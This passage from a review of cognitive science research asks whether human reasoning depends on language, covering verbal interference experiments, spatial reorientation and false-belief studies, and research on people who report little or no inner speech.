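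These late successes do not show that children need a word for "not". Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues cite evidence that children don't understand the logical meaning of "no", "not" or "or" in their first two years, so 20-month-olds seem to rule out a bucket before they understand those words. Feiman and colleagues also report that chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos almost always avoided an empty cup, starting from the first trial.

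A child can avoid an empty cup without understanding "or", by looking in the only place left. To test whether children understand "or", Mody and Carey hid one sticker in one pair of cups and another in a second pair, then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only a 50% chance. Young children almost never chose the empty cup (3 times in 208 trials), but they did not prefer the certain cup to the uncertain ones. Feiman and colleagues say children fail in this way before age four, while Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues say before age three.

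Children who fail the four-cup task may not yet have the concept "or", perhaps because they haven't learned the word, or the task may demand too much memory. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* reports that chimpanzees passed a simpler test of the same inference, which is evidence that the inference does not require words. But the paper also notes that infants fail even easier versions of the four-cup task. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) found that 36 children aged two or three used elimination to learn new words, to learn facts about a person and to find the winner of a race. Children can therefore probably reason by elimination before they master the words for it, though researchers still disagree about whether they can do so before 18 months.

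### Learning a concept through words

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, cite the work on homesigners, the Turkish children and Baldo's patients to argue that language transforms human thinking. In their view, a vocabulary is a collection of ready-made abstractions that many people have worked out over generations. Hardly anyone could invent number words on their own, but children easily learn them from others. Words also make abstract ideas compact and so easier to reason about.

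Lupyan and colleagues also argue that having separate brain areas for language and reasoning does not show that thinking is independent of language. As people become expert speakers, their brains may come to handle grammar and speech sounds in specialised areas. Those areas could then be inactive during a reasoning task even though language helped to build the abilities it requires. They explain in a similar way why people with aphasia can still understand others' beliefs. People learn what others think largely by being told, and adults who have a stroke have already learned this.

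Brain scans of adults therefore cannot settle how people learn to reason, but this does not undermine Kean and colleagues' conclusion, which covers only mature brains. A person can learn a concept through words without thinking in words afterwards, just as a dancer can learn steps from spoken instructions and later perform them without reciting anything. Lupyan and colleagues accept this distinction and say that their evidence does not imply that "the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". Homesigner studies thus support the acquisition claim, at least for large exact numbers, but not the claim that people reason in sentences.

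It is harder to tell whether homesigners lacked words or the information that other people's words carry. A child who hears "She thought it was a real cookie" encounters the verb "thought" but also learns that people can be wrong. The distinction matters most for false beliefs, which people often learn about through conversation, and less for number, because the homesigners handled money and knew that the experimenter wanted an exact answer.

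Fedorenko and colleagues could accept much of what Lupyan and colleagues say about learning. The two sides disagree more about whether words still help adults while they reason. Lupyan and colleagues argue that words do help, and cite experiments in which interfering with language made it harder for people to learn rules.

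## Experiments that block inner speech while people solve problems

Lupyan and colleagues argue that words help adults while they reason. Part of their evidence comes from verbal interference, in which people work on a problem while a second task keeps their inner speech busy. Johanne Nedergaard's doctoral thesis gives the example of trying to remember a phone number while saying the names of the months aloud. If people normally talk themselves through a problem, they should do worse when they can't. The method can be used with healthy adults, so neither brain damage nor an isolated childhood can affect the results. It mainly tests the tool claim, that people can reason without words but do it better with them.

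### Separating language from divided attention

People who do worse at a puzzle while talking may simply be distracted. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* cites research in which talking on a phone, even a hands-free one, impaired drivers as much as being drunk, though steering a car presumably takes no words. To find out whether distraction is the cause, researchers need a third condition, in which people do the puzzle along with an equally hard task that involves no words, such as tapping a rhythm.

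The scores in this table are invented.

| Main task | Alone | While repeating speech | While tapping an equally hard rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Solving a maze | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Fitting a jigsaw | 90% | 89% | 88% |

In card sorting, tapping lowers scores by 10 points and repeating speech lowers them by 30. If the two second tasks are equally hard, divided attention explains 10 points of the loss, and being unable to use language explains the other 20. In the maze, both second tasks lower scores by 30 points, so there is no sign that language helps. But someone who tested only repeated speech would see a 30-point drop in both card sorting and the maze, and might conclude that people solve mazes in words.

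The comparison fails if the rhythm is too easy. An easy rhythm might lower maze scores by only 10 points, and the results would look like those for card sorting. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* argues that researchers can conclude little about language unless the second tasks differ only in whether they are verbal. People may also put more effort into one task than the other, which is difficult to measure. Researchers usually match the second tasks by checking that both interfere equally with some other task, but tasks that interfere equally with looking at pictures may not interfere equally with remembering places.

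### Repeating a syllable and repeating heard speech

The most common way to block inner speech is articulatory suppression, in which people repeat a syllable or word such as "la" or "the". This occupies the muscles and brain areas that produce speech, as well as the phonological loop, a form of short-term memory in which people hold on to words by silently repeating them. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, give the example of keeping a security code in mind for the few seconds it takes to type it in. Someone repeating "la" can hardly rehearse the code. But saying "la" doesn't require choosing words or building sentences, so it need not occupy the parts of language that handle words and grammar, as Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009) point out in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*.

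In verbal shadowing, people repeat recorded speech aloud as they hear it. This should occupy more of the language system, because the language network responds to sentences people hear. It also takes much more attention, so the nonverbal comparison task has to be harder too, and people can shadow without following the meaning closely. In one of the best-known experiments, researchers trained people to repeat each word or syllable immediately instead of waiting for a whole phrase.

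De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies from the past decade that used articulatory suppression, and found no agreed way of doing it. People repeated anything from "ba" to "California" or "753", aloud, in a whisper or silently, at their own pace or a set one. Nobody can check whether someone is repeating a word silently. A real word may bring its meaning to mind, and a longer sequence takes up more memory. Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022), in *What is the interference in "verbal interference"?*, add that some people repeat nonsense syllables from memory and others copy them from a recording. Most of the 147 studies gave no explicit reason for their choice of syllables or words. So when two experiments give conflicting results about whether a task needs language, they may have blocked different things.

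### Tasks that suffer when people cannot talk to themselves

In 2022 Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan published a systematic review of 101 verbal interference studies. They sorted the main tasks into 11 categories, including memory, mental arithmetic, reasoning, task switching and finding one's way. The interfering tasks were of four kinds: articulatory suppression, shadowing, remembering verbal material and making judgements about words.

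According to Nedergaard, inner speech seems to help people remember rules that keep changing, hold numbers in mind during mental arithmetic and sort things into categories. The review found no convincing evidence that it helps with nonverbal reasoning, working out what other people think, or combining visual and spatial information to find one's way. Nedergaard adds that if people do a task just as well with their inner speech blocked, this doesn't prove that language plays no part in it, since blocking inner speech is only one way of testing for that.

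These results fit the evidence from aphasia fairly well. Many of the tasks that verbal interference impairs require people to remember something they can easily put into words. S.A., who could do long sums after losing most of his grammar and number words, did them on paper, where he could see the digits and didn't need to rehearse them. S.A. and G.S. also did well at nonverbal reasoning, which verbal interference doesn't clearly impair.

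Experiments on task switching provide some of the clearest evidence that inner speech helps. In 2003 Emerson and Miyake gave people lists of simple sums. Some lists had only one kind of sum, and others alternated between addition and subtraction. Alternating takes longer, and psychologists call the extra time the switch cost. If someone takes 40 seconds for a list with one kind of sum and 50 for a list that alternates, the switch cost is 10 seconds. If a second task slows both lists by 5 seconds, the switch cost is still 10, so a general slowdown does not count as evidence that language helps.

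Emerson and Miyake found that articulatory suppression increased the extra time people took to switch between adding and subtracting much more than foot tapping did. The increase was smaller when a plus or minus sign showed people which to do. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people silently remind themselves which task comes next, perhaps by saying "add" or "subtract". That would explain why the sign helps, since people who can see it need less reminding.

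This is good evidence for the tool claim, but it doesn't support the medium claim, that the steps of reasoning are steps in a natural language. The word "subtract" reminds a person which operation to do, but not how to do it. It also isn't the only possible reminder, since people who report little inner speech switch between adding and subtracting as well as others do. The same explanation could apply to the card-sorting experiment, where healthy people had to keep track of a changing rule and did worse while saying "na na na".

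Reminders may also help people before they start a task. De Livio and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by van 't Wout and Jarrold in which people did worse on a simple choice task if they had been under articulatory suppression while taking in the instructions. Inner speech also seems to help with physical effort. In an experiment by Nedergaard and colleagues, people sprinting on an exercise bike were worse at pushing themselves during a verbal second task than during a visual and spatial one. People who said they often talked to themselves were not affected more than others, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reports of inner speech.

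People may also use words to sort what they see. Speakers of different languages sometimes perform differently on tasks involving colour or movement. According to *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, these differences often disappear under verbal interference, and many researchers infer that people had been silently naming what they saw. But *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* warns that interference may affect more than language. If it distracts people so much that they miss the relevant details, a difference between two groups could disappear even if neither had been using words.

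### Finding a hidden object in a room with one blue wall

A well-known experiment supported Carruthers's view that people use sentences to join information from separate mental systems. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, took 16 students one at a time into a small rectangular room with three white walls and one short blue one. Each student watched someone hide keys in a corner, turned round at least ten times with eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were.

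Suppose the keys are in a corner with a short wall on the left and a long wall on the right. The opposite corner has the same arrangement of walls, so a person who remembers only the shape of the room will choose the correct corner half the time. To do better, the person has to remember that the short wall beside the keys was blue. Earlier studies found that rats, and children of 18 to 24 months, chose the two corners equally often even when they could have used the colour of a wall to identify the correct one. In another study, children began to succeed at about age six, when many of them also began to use "left" and "right" to describe places.

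Adults usually chose the correct corner when they had nothing else to do. But when they repeated recorded newspaper articles aloud as they listened, they chose the opposite corner about as often as the correct one, as rats and toddlers do. A second group of 16 did the same in a larger room. Another 16 clapped along with a changing rhythm instead. They did worse than when they had no second task, but they still chose the correct corner much more often than the opposite one.

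When interviewed, most of the shadowing students in the original group and the first larger-room group said they had noticed the blue wall early on, and several had tried to use it and failed. In a further experiment, 12 students only had to remember whether a sticker was behind the blue wall or a white one, and nearly all of them chose correctly while shadowing. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people need language to combine colour and position into a single thought, such as "left of the blue wall".

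This conclusion depends on clapping being as hard as shadowing. To check, the researchers had 15 people search for a letter L among many Ts while doing one of three second tasks. Shadowing speech disrupted the search no more than copying a rhythm did. But only five people did each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The search also didn't require remembering a place, as the main task did.

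In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) pointed out another possible problem with the experiment, which was that the students had been told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. They repeated the experiment with one group that got these vague instructions and a second group that was told they would have to find a hidden object and did a practice trial. A third group got the vague instructions and a spatial second task, in which they pictured a block letter such as F, mentally went round its corners, and said "yes" or "no" depending on where each corner was.

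| Instructions and second task | People | Correct corner without the second task | Correct corner with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, shadowing speech | 19 | 83% | 67% |
| Explicit, shadowing speech | 19 | 94% | 87% |
| Vague, picturing letters | 16 | 89% | 52% |

With vague instructions, shadowing harmed people's performance, but they still scored above the 50% or so expected from someone who relied only on the room's shape, so they used the blue wall some of the time. With explicit instructions, the drop from 94% to 87% was small enough to be due to chance. Picturing letters did the most harm, lowering scores to the level expected if people had ignored the wall completely.

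Ratliff and Newcombe did not check that picturing letters was as hard as shadowing, so it may have done more harm only because it was harder. Picturing letters also involved speaking, though only two words. The results from the group given explicit instructions are a bigger problem for Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues' account. This group also had practice, and the order of the conditions varied, so it is unclear which of these changes helped. But if people could combine colour and position only by forming a phrase like "left of the blue wall", knowing what to look for should not have let them do it while repeating something else.

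Ratliff and Newcombe also cite studies in which fish, chickens, pigeons and monkeys, which have no language, combined the shape of a space with a landmark. Animals in such studies get a great deal of training, which might explain their success, but it can't explain why children under two also used a coloured wall when the room was four times as large. A later study, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, found that shadowing disrupted adults only when the instructions were unclear and the room contained distracting visual information, so the original effect seems real but fragile. Words may help people decide what to remember about a room, but they aren't necessary for combining the information.

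### Other people's false beliefs while talking

The dispute about false beliefs centered on how hard the nonverbal task was. In *Thinking While Talking* (2007), Newton and de Villiers tested 81 adults with silent videos. An actor dressed as a rabbit hid carrots under a box, and a cat then moved them twice, sometimes while the rabbit watched and sometimes while it was away. People then chose the more likely ending, so they had to work out where the rabbit would look. They had trouble with the rabbit's false beliefs when they repeated speech as they heard it, but not when they tapped along with a rhythm. Newton and de Villiers took this as evidence that language plays a key role when adults reason about beliefs, even if the task uses no words.

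This result is hard to reconcile with P.H. and other patients who understood false beliefs after losing much of their grammar. Dungan and Saxe (2012), in *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference*, suspected that tapping had been too easy. Newton and de Villiers had matched tapping and speech shadowing by their effect on recognising faces, which requires little of the spatial memory needed to track where the carrots are. So Dungan and Saxe ran the test again with 72 students and two rhythms. Tapping at 125 beats per minute made no difference, which alone would have suggested that the test depends on language in particular. But at 150 beats per minute, students did about as badly as those who shadowed speech.

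For a second experiment, Dungan and Saxe first matched tapping and shadowing on how much they impaired memory for places. Fourteen people watched squares light up in a grid and then clicked on them in the same order. They remembered 5.9 squares on average with no second task, 4.8 while tapping and 4.7 while shadowing. Another 72 students then watched cartoons in which a cat moved a mouse's cheese between three buckets. Tapping and shadowing both made them worse at predicting where the mouse would look, with no reliable difference between the two. In more than 80% of the mistakes on false beliefs, they chose the bucket where the cheese really was.

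This experiment could have missed a modest effect of language. Each second task was paired with about 48 false-belief trials, so a real difference of 20 percentage points might not have been statistically reliable. However, *Belief attribution despite verbal interference* (2011) reached the same conclusion with a different method. In that study, 58 adults watched silent cartoons, some of which depended on a character's belief and others on a goal or a physical cause. Shadowing lowered their scores overall, but no more for the belief cartoons than for the others. If people needed sentences such as "Mary thinks that..." to represent a false belief, shadowing should have lowered scores more for the belief cartoons than for those about physical events such as colliding objects.

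The mistakes also may not have come from failing to understand beliefs. Even with no second task, only 12 of 16 students in Dungan and Saxe's first experiment got the false-belief question right. The other four attended a leading university, and it is very unlikely that they couldn't understand that a rabbit might be wrong. More likely, some of them didn't realise that the rabbit's belief mattered, and a second task of any kind could make that easier to miss.

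Dungan and Saxe accept that people may still use language to reason about beliefs when nothing stops them. They also suggest a way to reconcile Newton and de Villiers's view with that of the aphasia researchers. Adults might normally think about beliefs in words, and people with aphasia might learn another method over the years after a stroke, while someone shadowing speech for a minute has no time to learn one. This explanation is possible, but there is little reason to prefer it when a hard enough tapping task impairs performance as much as shadowing does.

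### How much of language the method blocks

Kean and colleagues argue that repeating syllables leaves the language network largely free. If they are right, a person saying "la" over and over might still have words and grammar available for thinking. An experiment in which people repeat syllables could then show that they rehearse the sounds of words, but if the repetition had no effect on their performance, they could still have been thinking in silent sentences.

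Bek and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing two kinds of shadowing. People repeated news articles in one and nonsense syllables, which have no words or grammar, in the other. If a task depends on words and grammar, repeating the articles should impair performance more.

Bek and colleagues first gave 91 adults two drawing and building tasks. Some people did the tasks while shadowing, which means repeating speech aloud as they heard it. Shadowing articles or syllables didn't affect how quickly people copied patterns with coloured blocks. When people shadowed while copying a complicated figure, they made more mistakes and later remembered the figure less well. Articles and syllables reduced their accuracy about equally. Bek and colleagues suggest that people normally silently name parts of the figure, such as "cross" or "triangle", and that both kinds of shadowing prevented this.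 But nobody did a nonverbal second task, so distraction could also explain the result.

Bek and colleagues then repeated the search for a hidden object with a white sheet on one dark wall, and analysed the results of 24 people. Again, shadowing articles did no more harm than shadowing syllables. People did slightly worse with the syllables, but the difference was not reliable. In both conditions they did far better than the 25% expected from guessing, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the shape of the room alone would get someone to 50%, and nobody searched with the sheet in place and no shadowing. The comparison between articles and syllables doesn't have this weakness, and it counts against the idea that people need words and grammar to combine the sheet with the shape of the room.

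People may still be able to use grammar for another task while shadowing a news article. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues assumed that nobody can use the same language mechanisms for two tasks at once. This is reasonable for speech, since the mouth can say only one thing at a time, but less certain for the language network. A person might switch quickly between the recording and the problem, especially when the recording pauses or becomes predictable. The finding that shadowing does no special harm to reasoning about beliefs is therefore less decisive than the cases of patients who had permanently lost the relevant grammar.

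If people do worse on a task when their inner speech is blocked, that can show they usually use inner speech for it, but not that they have no other way to do it. Someone who relies on silently saying "subtract" will slow down when they can't, but after a week of practice with a mental picture of a minus sign, they might do as well as before. Most experiments last less than an hour, which gives people little chance to find such a substitute.

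## Tests of people who report little or no inner voice

Jesse Koski, a 34-year-old in Finland, says he has never had words in his mind. In BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, he compares each thought to a bubble containing concepts, images and feelings. While someone else who has lost their keys might silently ask where they put them, Koski has a sense that something is missing, a picture of the places in his home where the keys could be, and a feeling of dread. He has trouble turning his thoughts into words on the spot. When someone gives him instructions, he has forgotten the second step by the time he hears the third.

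Unlike participants in a verbal interference experiment, people like Koski have had their whole lives to find substitutes for inner speech. If they do as well as others on a task that verbal interference disrupts, inner speech is probably one of several ways to do the task.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) were the first to test systematically whether people with little inner speech perform differently from others. After consulting people who say they have no inner speech, they proposed calling its absence *anendophasia*, from Greek roots meaning "without", "inner" and "speech".

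### Choosing people by questionnaire

Nedergaard and Lupyan started with 1,037 students and paid online workers who had already filled in a questionnaire about how they think. One statement about inner speech described thinking about problems by having a conversation with oneself. Other statements covered mental pictures, including whether the person enjoys using them to reminisce. The questionnaire measures how much people tend to use inner speech, not whether they can.

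The researchers invited people whose average score on the inner-speech statements was at most 3.5 or at least 4.25. The final groups were 46 low scorers, all from the bottom fifth of the original sample, and 47 high scorers from the top 29%. The two groups were similar in age, gender and education. Four low scorers, but no high scorers, had a first language other than English, which might have slightly lowered the low scorers' results on tasks with English words.

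In a later set of questions, high scorers said they rehearsed future conversations and went over past ones much more often than low scorers did. They also gave higher estimates of how many people talk to themselves in their heads. If people generally assume that others think as they do, that could explain why researchers long treated inner speech as universal. Koski assumed the opposite, and thought films gave characters an inner monologue only for effect.

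### Remembering words and judging rhymes

In the first task, people saw five written words, one at a time, and then typed them in order. Some lists contained words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "wart". Others contained words that look alike but sound different, such as "rough", "cough" and "dough". The rest contained words with no particular resemblance.

In the second task, people saw two pictures and had five seconds to decide whether the names of the objects rhymed. Some rhyming names had similar spellings, like "sock" and "clock", and others did not, like "drawer" and "door". Because the names did not appear on the screen, people had to think of both and compare their sounds.

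| Test | 47 people with more inner speech | 46 people with less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in order (of 5) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words that look alike (of 5) | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike (of 5) | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spellings | 92% | 84% |
| Rhymes with different spellings | 84% | 78% |
| Pairs that do not rhyme | 98% | 96% |

People with less inner speech recalled fewer words and made more mistakes about rhymes. If inner speech made no difference, a link this strong would arise by chance in about one in 90 studies for recall and one in 200 for rhymes. These odds are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. People with less inner speech were also about a tenth of a second slower at judging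 rhymes, but this difference was not statistically reliable, though some summaries report it as a finding.

Lists of words that sound alike are usually hard to remember because people confuse the sounds. Nedergaard and Lupyan thought that people with less inner speech might rely less on sounds and so be less confused. But compared with unrelated words, low scorers remembered 0.67 fewer words that sounded alike and high scorers 0.76 fewer, and these decreases did not differ reliably. The low scorers therefore probably also stored the words partly as sounds, even if they did not experience saying or hearing them.

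### Switching between sums and comparing animals

The third task was similar to Emerson and Miyake's experiment on switching between addition and subtraction. People saw 30 numbers and had to add 3 to each, subtract 3 from each, or alternate. In some of the alternating lists, a colour or a plus or minus sign showed them which operation to use. In another, they had to remember which operation they had just done.

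People with little inner speech were no slower to switch between operations than people with more of it, though they should have been if people need inner speech to remind themselves what comes next. When they had to alternate without a cue, both groups took about 0.27 seconds longer per sum than when they did only one operation. The high scorers got 95% of these sums right and the low scorers 93%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

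The low scorers may have used other reminders. Nedergaard says in the University of Copenhagen's *People without an inner voice have poorer verbal memory* (2024) that some participants tapped with their index finger for one operation and their middle finger for the other. This would explain why people who rarely use inner speech do the task just as well, even though blocking inner speech slows people who normally rely on it. But 13 of the low scorers said they had talked to themselves aloud during the task, so some were still using words.

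The fourth task tested whether words affect how people see things. People looked at two black silhouettes of cats or dogs and decided whether they were identical. They took 0.92 seconds to tell apart two different dogs or two different cats, compared with 0.84 seconds for a dog and a cat. People may automatically think of the word "dog" for both dogs, which makes them seem more alike. If so, people with less inner speech should show a smaller delay, but the delay was about the same in both groups. Either the delay does not depend on words, or people respond too quickly for inner speech to matter.

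The study could have missed modest differences in the last two tasks. It had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group ahead of about 73% of the other group. It was less able to detect a difference in how much each group slowed down when switching. So the results make a large disadvantage in switching unlikely, but they do not show that the groups switch equally well.

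### When people talked aloud

After each task, people reported whether they had talked aloud. In the memory task, 13 low scorers and 10 high scorers had done so. In the rhyming task, nearly half of each group had. Among people who stayed silent, those with less inner speech did worse on both tasks. Low scorers who talked aloud did about as well as high scorers.

This suggests that the low scorers could handle the sounds of words well when they spoke them. Their disadvantage seems to come from not repeating words silently, and they could make up for it by repeating them aloud. Some people do this in daily life. *Scientists Explore Why Some People Can't Imagine Sounds* (Tricoles, 2025) describes Sang Hyun Kim, a doctoral student and trumpet player in New Zealand who says he cannot imagine any sounds. He whispers to himself when he wants to think something over, and he hums a tune before playing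 it. A person with little inner speech may therefore still do a lot of thinking in words.

The evidence about talking aloud is weaker than the evidence for the overall differences. Only 13 low scorers talked aloud in the memory task, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about such comparisons. Participants also chose whether to talk, so those who did may have been more motivated or more aware of what helps them. In a better experiment, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the low scorers to say the words aloud and the other half to stay silent.

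Alternatively, the low scorers may have been less conscientious in general, or less good at observing their own minds, which would explain both their questionnaire answers and their worse task performance. Nedergaard and Lupyan cannot rule this out, but a general lack of effort should have harmed performance on all four tasks, and it did not.

### Whether anyone has no inner speech at all

Nedergaard and Lupyan claim in their paper's title that not everybody has an inner voice. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that their results are an original contribution but argues that they provide no compelling evidence for that claim. This seems right, since comparing people who sleep a lot with people who sleep little could show that sleep affects memory, but not that some people never sleep.

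Nedergaard and Lupyan had already conceded part of this point in 2024, when they wrote that many of their low scorers reported some inner speech and that researchers should screen a larger group to find people who report none. Nedergaard later told BBC Science Focus that the 46 low scorers included both people who never experience inner speech and people who rarely do. The group's average scores therefore cannot show whether people with no inner speech do worse than people with a little. Those with none might do worse still, or they might have developed better substitutes.

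Lind's objection makes it hard to say how common anendophasia is, though it does not undermine the finding that people with less inner speech did worse at recalling words and judging rhymes. The University of Copenhagen says 5 to 10% of the population have anendophasia, but the 2024 study cannot support any such estimate, because it selected people from the lower end of a scale instead of counting those who report no inner speech. Nedergaard told BBC Science Focus that further research is needed to find out how many people have no inner speech at all. The term has also become looser. Cleveland Clinic's *Anendophasia*, last updated in March 2026, defines it as the "absence or near-absence" of an inner voice.

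Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, told BBC Science Focus that he would rather emphasise how much inner speech varies than single out one group. He worries that the name makes a normal difference sound like a condition that needs treatment. Nedergaard thinks the name does more good than harm because it has made researchers and the public more aware of these differences.

Whether someone has no inner speech also depends on what counts as inner speech. PsyPost's *Deep aphantasia* describes Loren, a woman with no inner voice or mental pictures. She experiences a planned speech as a series of imagined mouth movements, gestures and postures. If inner speech includes imagining the act of speaking, as Nedergaard and Lupyan say it can, Loren arguably has some, even though she hears no inner voice.

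A physical measure of inner speech would help researchers settle such cases, since people can be wrong about their own experience. Researchers already have such a measure for mental pictures. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright shape, but the pupils of people who say they have no mental pictures do not, according to Nautilus' *People Who Can’t Picture Sound in Their Minds* (2024). Brain activity might provide a similar measure for inner speech. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* reports that activity in areas that control speech is higher when a person's inner speech feels louder. This is evidence that people's descriptions of their inner speech correspond to something in the brain, but low activity in these areas would not prove that someone is thinking without words, since verbal thought need not feel like speech.

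### People who cannot imagine sounds

Related research concerns people who cannot imagine sounds of any kind. *Anauralia* (Hinwar and Lambert, 2021) studied 128 people, 29 of whom had no auditory imagery. Only one of the 29 had typical visual imagery, so people who lack auditory imagery usually have weak or absent visual imagery too.

An inability to imagine sounds differs from a lack of inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that many people who lack inner speech can imagine music, although Koski says he cannot. Jessie Donaldson, who has played the flute for decades, told Tricoles that she can hear her own thoughts but cannot imagine a dog's bark or her husband's voice. Studies of people like her therefore provide only indirect evidence about inner speech, but they can help show whether people can process sounds that they do not consciously imagine.

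In *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) tested 29 people without visual imagery, 21 of whom also reported little or no auditory imagery, and 30 people with typical imagery. Participants read a line from a well-known song, such as "I wanna dance with somebody", and decided which of two marked syllables had the higher note. An experimenter stayed in the room to make sure nobody hummed or sang. The people without visual imagery were about as fast and accurate as the others, even when the researchers included only the 21 with the weakest auditory imagery. The groups also did not differ reliably in deciding which of two recently learned voices a blended voice belonged to.

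People who report no imagined sounds may be using them without being aware of it, or they may have a stricter idea of what counts as a vivid sound. The tests may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference. In the song task, the data favoured "no difference" by less than two to one. Among people with typical imagery, those who reported more vivid sounds did somewhat better at the song task (correlation 0.32), which suggests that imagining sounds helps.

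In a small unpublished experiment at the University of Auckland, described in Nautilus, 10 people who cannot imagine sounds and 10 who can had to remember lists of similar-sounding words, such as "cab", "can", "cad" and "cap". The researchers expected the similarity to confuse people who cannot imagine sounds less, but both groups found the task equally difficult. Similar sounds also confused Nedergaard and Lupyan's low scorers about as much as everyone else. Both studies suggest that people can use the sounds of words without experiencing them. Zoé Schelp, who worked on the Auckland experiment, suggests instead that these people cannot imagine hearing a sound but can still speak silently.

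In *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues tested this more directly by disrupting silent speech. They asked 10 people who hear no inner voice, 14 who hear only a weak one and 29 with typical auditory imagery to judge rhymes, once under articulatory suppression, which interferes with planning speech, and once while tapping a foot. Suppression slowed all three groups, but it reduced accuracy more in people with typical imagery than in the other two groups.

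Pesci and colleagues conclude that people can compare the sounds of words using a representation that they neither hear nor prepare to speak. If this is right, people can process language in detail without an inner voice, and articulatory suppression blocks something that some people hardly use. Its average effect in an experiment would then depend on who takes part. But the evidence is preliminary, because the most important group had only 10 people, and the researchers have begun a larger study. The cycling experiment described earlier also found a different pattern, since a verbal task impaired people who often talked to themselves no more than it impaired others.

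### What is known about their reasoning

None of Nedergaard and Lupyan's four tasks tested logical reasoning. Two involved the sounds of words, where inner speech has an obvious use. In the arithmetic task, participants only had to add or subtract 3, and the difficult part was remembering which to do. The study supports the tool claim for remembering words and judging rhymes, but it does not show whether people with little inner speech are better or worse at working out what follows from a set of facts.

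The closest thing to such a test comes from research on visual imagery. *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia* compared 45 people who lacked visual imagery with 51 who had it. Those without visual imagery also reported much weaker imagined sounds. The participants solved pattern puzzles from Raven's matrices, sorted cards by a changing rule, explained how pairs of words such as "dream" and "reality" are alike, and recalled digits in reverse order. On each test, the analysis favoured the conclusion that the groups did not differ.

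Vivid imagined sounds therefore do not seem necessary for solving pattern puzzles or finding a hidden rule. But the people without visual imagery said they relied on words more than the others did, for example by remembering a scene as a description. PsyPost's article describes Derek, who, like Loren, has never had a mental picture while awake, but who thinks entirely in words. So the study cannot show how well people reason without words. Its participants were also an unusual group, since about 1,200 people opened the link and only 96 finished all the tasks.

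Even if someone who reports no inner speech scored well on a reasoning test, the score would not settle whether reasoning takes place in words. Nedergaard and Lupyan say they cannot tell from their measurements whether people with little inner speech think differently or are just less aware of the words they use. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen that she would like to find out whether these people lack only the sound of words or do not think in language at all.

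Researchers could give the number puzzles that S.A. and G.S. solved to people who report no inner speech, and scan their language networks while they search for the rule. If the small response that Kean and colleagues found in those networks comes from people silently naming the rules, it should be weaker or absent in people who never name them, and these people should solve the puzzles just as well.

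## How well people's reports of their thinking match the thinking

Nedergaard and Lupyan chose their groups by questionnaire, so their study depends on people knowing roughly how often they talk to themselves. People can be wrong about this because they may not remember whether words went through their heads. Even when they remember the words correctly, they can be wrong about what determined their judgement. A shopper might correctly recall thinking "these stockings feel softer" but have picked them for some other reason. Psychologists test reports of inner speech by asking people about single moments, and test people's explanations with experiments in which the researchers control the cause.

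### Asking about one moment at a time

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed descriptive experience sampling to replace general estimates with descriptions of particular moments. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random a few times a day. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through these moments with them in detail. Participants repeat this over several days because most people need practice.

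Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter described one such moment in 2008. When the beeper sounded, a woman called Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. The interviewer tries to find out how the participant experienced a thought like this. If the participant mentions words, the interviewer asks which words and whether the participant seemed to be saying or hearing them. If the participant mentions a picture, the interviewer asks what was in it. Abigail reported no words and no picture of either vehicle, yet she was sure what she had been wondering.

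Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought that a person doesn't experience as words, pictures or other symbols. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, it occurred in roughly a quarter of the sampled moments, about as often as inner speech. Abigail's report is evidence that people don't experience every thought as silent talk, though she may still have used English without experiencing it.

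People report much more inner speech on questionnaires than they do when a beeper interrupts them. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (2022), Hurlburt and colleagues used both methods with the same people. On questionnaires, they put the frequency of their inner speech at about 70%, but they reported it in fewer than 20% of the moments sampled with the beeper.

Part of the gap may arise because the methods measure different things. A woman who silently says one nine-second sentence to herself every minute might reasonably say that she talks to herself constantly, but a random beep would interrupt a sentence only 15% of the time. One of the questionnaires also asked how often people talk to themselves in specific situations, which may be the ones where they do it most. The sampled figure is probably the better estimate of how much of people's experience consists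 of inner speech, because participants only have to remember a moment that has just passed.

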